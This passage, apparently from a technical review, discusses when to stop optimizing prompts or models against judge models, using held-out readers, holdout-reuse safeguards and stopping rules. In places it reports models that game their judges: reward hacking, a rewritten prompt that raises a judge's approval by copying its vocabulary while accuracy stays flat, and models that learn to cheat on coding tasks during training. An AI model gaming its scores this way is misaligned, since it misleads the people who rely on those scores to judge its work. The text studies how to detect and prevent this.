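Neither kind of variety guarantees that a skill suits a new job. The researchers developed one version of a skill for handling PDF files for project managers and another for data scientists. Used for the role it was developed for, the skill improved results by 11.7 points on project managers' tasks and 6.2 points on data scientists' tasks. Using either version for the other role lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

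### What extra readers cost

Ten readers need ten times as many calls as one to score the same candidates, so with 1,000 calls, one reader can choose among 1,000 texts and ten readers among 100. In the normal model with equal variances, a person gains 2.29 points from the text chosen by one reader, 2.39 from the text chosen by ten independent readers, and only 2.01 if the ten readers have a correlation of 0.5. A longer search with one reader is therefore a better use of the calls than the correlated panel, unless rare or harmful quirks make the longer search dangerous.

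Some designs reduce the compute needed to use several readers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one main network and differ only in their final layers or in small trained additions, and methods that average several models' weights into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that these designs have a drawback, because readers built on the same pretrained network share more errors.

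Optimizing for a group also reduces each member's gain. In the first table, a training reader gains 3.55 points when the search optimizes for it alone and 2.63 when it is one of ten independent readers. If the text will only ever go to one known model, the loss brings no benefit.

Each reader added to the search leaves one fewer for testing. With a correlation of 0.5, going from three training readers to four raises the person's share only from 0.60 to 0.62. Someone with access to four models would have to use their only held-out reader in the search to get that improvement, leaving none for testing.

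More readers mostly delay overoptimization. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement of the chosen text's quality, apart from any constant bias, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \log n}{m_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Doubling the effective number of readers therefore squares the number of candidates allowed under the same limit, for example from 100 to 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number never exceeds 2, however large the panel, so it can double at most once.

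## Can held-out readers show when to stop?

Held-out readers can show when a text stops improving for others, but the best place to stop depends on the goal. Take the earlier example in which useful information levels off at 10 points, while each step's quirks add a point for the training reader and cost the held-out reader 0.2 points. Three reasonable targets give three stopping points on the same curve:

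| Target | Stop after step | Training reader's gain | Held-out reader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal share of at least 0.5 | 3 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Each step worth at least 0.5 points to the held-out reader | 4 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Held-out reader's peak | 6 | 15.5 | 8.3 |

Stopping at the peak suits a text for many unknown readers when searching takes little effort. Requiring a minimum marginal share is more cautious, because it ends the search while much of each improvement still carries over. This helps if the eventual readers may differ from the training reader more than the held-out reader does. The middle target balances the gain against the effort of another step.

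Sometimes the search for a better prompt isn't worth starting. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA ran for almost 10 hours on a hand-tuned prompt and returned the original. SkillOpt ran for more than 11 hours and rejected all 20 of its proposed edits.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of target. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with the strong judge, their panel's rubric scores peaked near the end of training. But when the same panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model. The best stopping point could therefore be near the end of training or before training starts, depending on the measure.

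### A procedure for choosing a version

Someone who can run the whole search before choosing could proceed as follows:

1. Before the search, divide the readers into three groups, for training, for choosing the stopping point and for a final test. Divide the tasks the same way.
2. Save the starting text and later versions at increasing pressure, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds.
3. Give every saved version to the second group of readers, using the same new tasks for each version.
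4. Smooth each reader's curve, for example by averaging each version's gain with its neighbours'.
5. Choose the version that meets the target. If the target is the peak, take the earliest version whose smoothed gain is within one standard error of the best.
6. Test the starting text and the chosen version once on the final group of readers.

Choosing an early version near the peak loses little of the gain, because most curves are flat there. If the final test fails, the safe choice is to keep the starting text, because trying the next-best version on the same readers would turn the final test into another round of selection.

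*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) took a similar approach when optimizing prompts for checking clinical notes, although it tested new tasks rather than new readers. The search found improvements of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept prompts, but they disappeared on 47 other consultations. One apparent gain of 5.2 points came from 8 wins and 3 losses, a difference that chance could easily produce. Because the researchers had measured the original prompts on the 47 consultations before the search, they needed only one final comparison. They kept the original prompts.

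### How repeated checks turn a held-out reader into a training reader

A held-out reader stays independent only if its results don't influence the text. Suppose a search keeps a new sentence only if both the training reader and the held-out reader improve. The held-out reader's quirks then affect which sentences the search keeps, even though that reader never proposes any wording.

In the normal model, suppose information and each reader's quirks have a variance of 1, and a search picks the best of 100 candidates. If the search uses only reader A's score, readers B and C each gain 1.77 points, so B's gain correctly predicts C's. If it uses the average of A's and B's scores, C's gain rises to 2.05 points, but B's rises to 3.07 and now overstates C's by half.

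Reusing the same tasks causes a related problem even when the reader has no quirks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list "checking a stopping condition" among the uses of held-out data that can cause overfitting. They demonstrated such overfitting with 20,000 randomly labeled data points, half for training and half held out.

Each data point had 10,000 attributes. The simulated analyst kept those that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves of the data, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The held-out accuracy was too high because the analyst had already used that half to check individual attributes.

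Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. It compares the scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added. A budget limits how often this second case can happen. The analyst can then ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

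*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants see a public score after every submission. An entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance and combine them by majority vote. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ items, the combined answer beats chance on those items by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it does no better than chance on other items.

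The Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so $k$ random guesses produce only about $\log k$ new scores. But in data from a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even with ordinary scoring. They suggest that reusing held-out data does less harm when people check only whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best.

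For text optimization, choosing once among saved versions is therefore much safer than consulting the held-out reader at every rewrite. If someone must consult the reader during the search, it helps to do so rarely and to pass back only "stop" or "continue", not scores or comments on mistakes.

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against chance patterns in a limited set of tasks, but not against a reader's quirks. If an odd phrase raises one reader's success on every possible task, both methods will correctly confirm the improvement for that reader. Extending their guarantees to new readers would require a large random sample of readers rather than three or four models.

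### How many tasks it takes to see a decline

If a reader gets half of 500 tasks right, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point drop between two versions could easily be noise.

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each version gets its own sample of tasks, the number needed per version is about

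$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. For a 2-point fall from about 50%, this gives roughly 9,800 tasks per version. With only 500, the smallest fall that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 9 points.

Giving both versions the same tasks helps because most outcomes don't change. Let $q$ be the fraction of tasks that the reader gets right with one version and wrong with the other. The number needed is then about

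$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| Tasks whose outcome changes | Tasks needed to detect a 2-point fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 970 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 50% | 9,800 |

If 10% of outcomes change, a 2-point fall means the reader loses 6% of the tasks and gains 4%. The tasks it always passes or always fails no longer add noise. If the reader's answers are partly random, outcomes will change even when the text doesn't. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces that noise.

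For this reason, Blum and Hardt used paired tests to compare the top 10 submissions in the competition. Even with 8,400 items, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple tests.

Many prompt searches use far fewer tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the last two candidates had longer prompts and scored lower on 24 validation tasks, so the optimizer kept an earlier, shorter version. A larger test covered only the starting and selected prompts, so it couldn't confirm that the later versions were worse.

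Choosing the highest point on a noisy curve also exaggerates the gain. Suppose 20 saved versions are no better than the starting text, and each has a different outcome from it on 10% of 500 tasks. Under the earlier formula for selection noise, the highest-scoring version would appear to gain about 3.5 points. The apparent gain would actually be smaller because neighbouring versions share some of their noise, but the chosen version would still need a final test on new tasks.

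In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation tasks and 5.2 on new ones. Of the 12 that improved in validation, nine also improved on the new tasks. Every test used the same reader, so the smaller gain on new tasks did not come from a change of reader.

Testing more tasks can't make up for having too few readers. Suppose the true effect of a late rewrite varies between readers with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three independent readers, the average effect has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, even with unlimited tasks. Detecting an average fall of 2 points would take about 18 readers, and more if their errors overlap, because they are then equivalent to fewer independent readers.

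### Stopping when improvement fades

A simple rule is to stop after the score falls several times in a row and return to the best version. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule for reinforcement learning on a shared computing platform. Its version stops a run when a separate evaluation score falls twice in a row, ignoring the reward being optimized.

They tested the rule on simulated curves. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising apart from noise. The rule stopped 99% of the overoptimized runs and 1.5% of the others. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were overoptimized.

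A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the overoptimized runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The loss levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run, so it couldn't distinguish them.

EvalStop's accuracy depended on noise in the evaluation score:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stopped runs that were overoptimized | Overoptimized runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
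|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

The number of declines required and the spacing of the checks also mattered. Requiring one decline stopped 127 of the 200 jobs, requiring two stopped 93, and requiring four stopped only two. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%, because a second decline came too late.

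The simulated declines were large, between 0.10 and 0.30. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a text truly improves by 1 percentage point between checks, and each check uses 500 new tasks at about 50% accuracy. Three successive scores will still fall twice in a row by chance about 7% of the time, so 20 checks will produce about 1.2 such false alarms on average. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training runs.

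*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) uses each task's outcome instead of only the average. The method suits searches such as SkillOpt and GEPA, in which the best score so far can stay flat for many rounds because the optimizer rejects every proposal. A flat score doesn't show whether those proposals were nearly good enough or much worse.

For each task $i$, let $X_i$ be 1 if the proposed text fixes a failure, −1 if it breaks a success and 0 if it changes nothing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest average gain worth another round. The method accumulates evidence that proposals have fallen below that level by multiplying together the factors

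$$1+\lambda(\varepsilon-X_i)$$

over all tasks and rounds, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly each result counts. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an unchanged outcome multiplies the total by 1.004, a broken success by 1.404 and a fixed failure by 0.604. If 200 outcomes stay unchanged in each round, the total passes 20 in the fourth round and the search stops.

The method starts a new total at every round, so early gains don't hide a later stall. When a total passes the threshold, the method estimates that useful improvement ended at the round where that total began, and it returns the version from just before that round.

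On SearchQA's trivia questions, this rule stopped SkillOpt after 4 of 40 rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on new questions, compared with 82.00% for the full search. The shorter search used 91.6% fewer tokens, and across three benchmarks the reduction ranged from 48.4% to 91.6%. In another case, the rule stopped the search before a late update that exploited the scoring.

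With a threshold of 20, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds if proposals remain worthwhile, which is modest protection for a 40-round search. The tests also used the same reader for optimization and evaluation, so they show when that reader's gains ran out, not when the text stopped helping other readers. The same calculation could use a held-out reader's outcomes, but that reader would then be part of the selection process.

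### A signal from the model being trained

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The *self-internalization gap* measures how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the grading rubric.

For each of 300 questions, they gave the model the rubric and generated 10 answers. They then calculated how probable the model found each answer with and without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

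$$\Delta = \text{average of }\left[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right].$$

For example, if the tokens' typical probability is 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.5)$, or −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

In the four rubric training runs described earlier, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to decide when to stop the two weak-judge runs.

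The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, which would make the signal useless. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both weak-judge runs and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high and fairly stable. Longer answers didn't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

They repeated the weak-judge medical run with two larger models. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked at step 325, while the panel's score was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while choosing it by the training judge's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

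These results are promising, but the correlations are high partly because both measures rise through most of training. The researchers also found each peak after seeing the whole run. They didn't test a rule for stopping during training, when it isn't yet clear whether a small dip will last. Each setting had only one training run.

The gap also can't detect anything the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing through the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The gap applies only when the writer is in training and its probabilities are available, so a search that rewrites a prompt for a fixed model has no equivalent signal.

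Other internal signals can be misleading. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), models trained directly on preferred answers had better win rates at checkpoints with higher evaluation loss, so stopping at the lowest loss gave a worse model.

### Stopping before a decline is possible

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that prevents any decline, provided one knows how much the optimized reward could differ from the true one. They studied small decision problems, such as moving around a grid, where an agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation.

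Each possible behaviour can be represented by these frequencies as a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a behaviour earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction increases both rewards.

When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy most. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. Every turn makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance, so slow progress on the proxy is a warning.

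Suppose the true reward is at most $\theta$ degrees from the proxy, and the next stretch of the path is $\varphi$ degrees from the proxy. The true reward can't fall along that stretch if $\varphi + \theta$ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{the steepest possible proxy gain}.$$

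If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the search stops when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate.

The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall, even though most would keep rising. Most experiments had no decline even without the rule, so the lost reward is hard to justify unless a decline would be very harmful.

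Setting $\theta$ too low breaks the guarantee, and setting it too high loses more reward than necessary. For texts, the correlation between two readers' scores on ordinary candidates could serve as a rough substitute for $\cos\theta$. A correlation of 0.9 would mean stopping when the rate of improvement falls to 44% of its initial value, and a correlation of 0.5 would mean stopping at 87%. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that searches over text follow the same geometry.

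### Readers that peak too late or too early

A held-out model that shares quirks with the training reader can keep improving after people have stopped benefiting. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the held-out reader with the 0.2-point loss per step is a person, and a held-out model has the same loss but also gains 0.15 points per step from a shared quirk. The person's gain peaks between steps 6 and 7, and the model's peaks just after step 9. If the shared quirk adds more than 0.2 points per step, the model's gain never peaks, while the person's has fallen to 6.0 points by step 20.

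A judge's preference for certain vocabulary could have this effect. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a rewritten prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. A second judge with similar preferences might also have approved the explanations, while a count of correctly identified defects would have shown no improvement.

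A weaker held-out reader's score may peak too early, because a small model may lose track of a skill as it grows from a few rules into a long manual, even if every addition would help a stronger reader. A very strong reader may level off early because it already knows the advice. Plotting each reader separately helps, as does checking whether a text optimized for the weaker reader can still raise that reader's score. If it can't, that reader's plateau is little evidence that the original text has started to fit the quirks of the reader it was optimized for.

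A stopping point from one search may not suit another. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, with the same questions and weak judge, the panel's score was highest at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model and at step 400 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The timing can change even between repeats of the same training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. They found that the step at which cheating became dominant varied substantially across training recipes and repeated runs. Their simulator therefore uses a few smaller runs to predict a range of likely steps. They used it to choose an order of training tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before cheating became dominant.

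Aouad and colleagues derive a KL budget from the amount of preference data. This budget is similarly limited because it applies to judges trained on comparisons, not to an arbitrary pair of readers.

### Tests on readers that had no part in the choice

No published study seems to have chosen a stopping point with one group of readers and then confirmed it on another group that had no part in the search or the choice, though a few come close.

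*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, the stopped model did much better than one trained to the end with an ordinary reward model, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 was separate from the reward model, but the paper also used it to identify hacked answers elsewhere in the study, so it wasn't a completely new reader.

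Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench results offer a partial check in hindsight. In the weak-judge medical run, the self-internalization gap peaked at step 250 and the HealthBench score at step 200. These close peaks are encouraging because HealthBench's judge and criteria differed from those used in training. But the researchers didn't commit to step 250 before looking, and HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as the training judge and one member of the panel.

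A better test could reuse checkpoints like these without new training. One panel judge's scores would determine the stopping point, and the other two judges would grade only the untrained model, the chosen checkpoint and the last one. Repeating this with each judge in turn would show how much the choice depends on which judge is used. A group of physicians could also compare the same three versions without the rubric, to test whether a stopping point chosen by a model also suits people.
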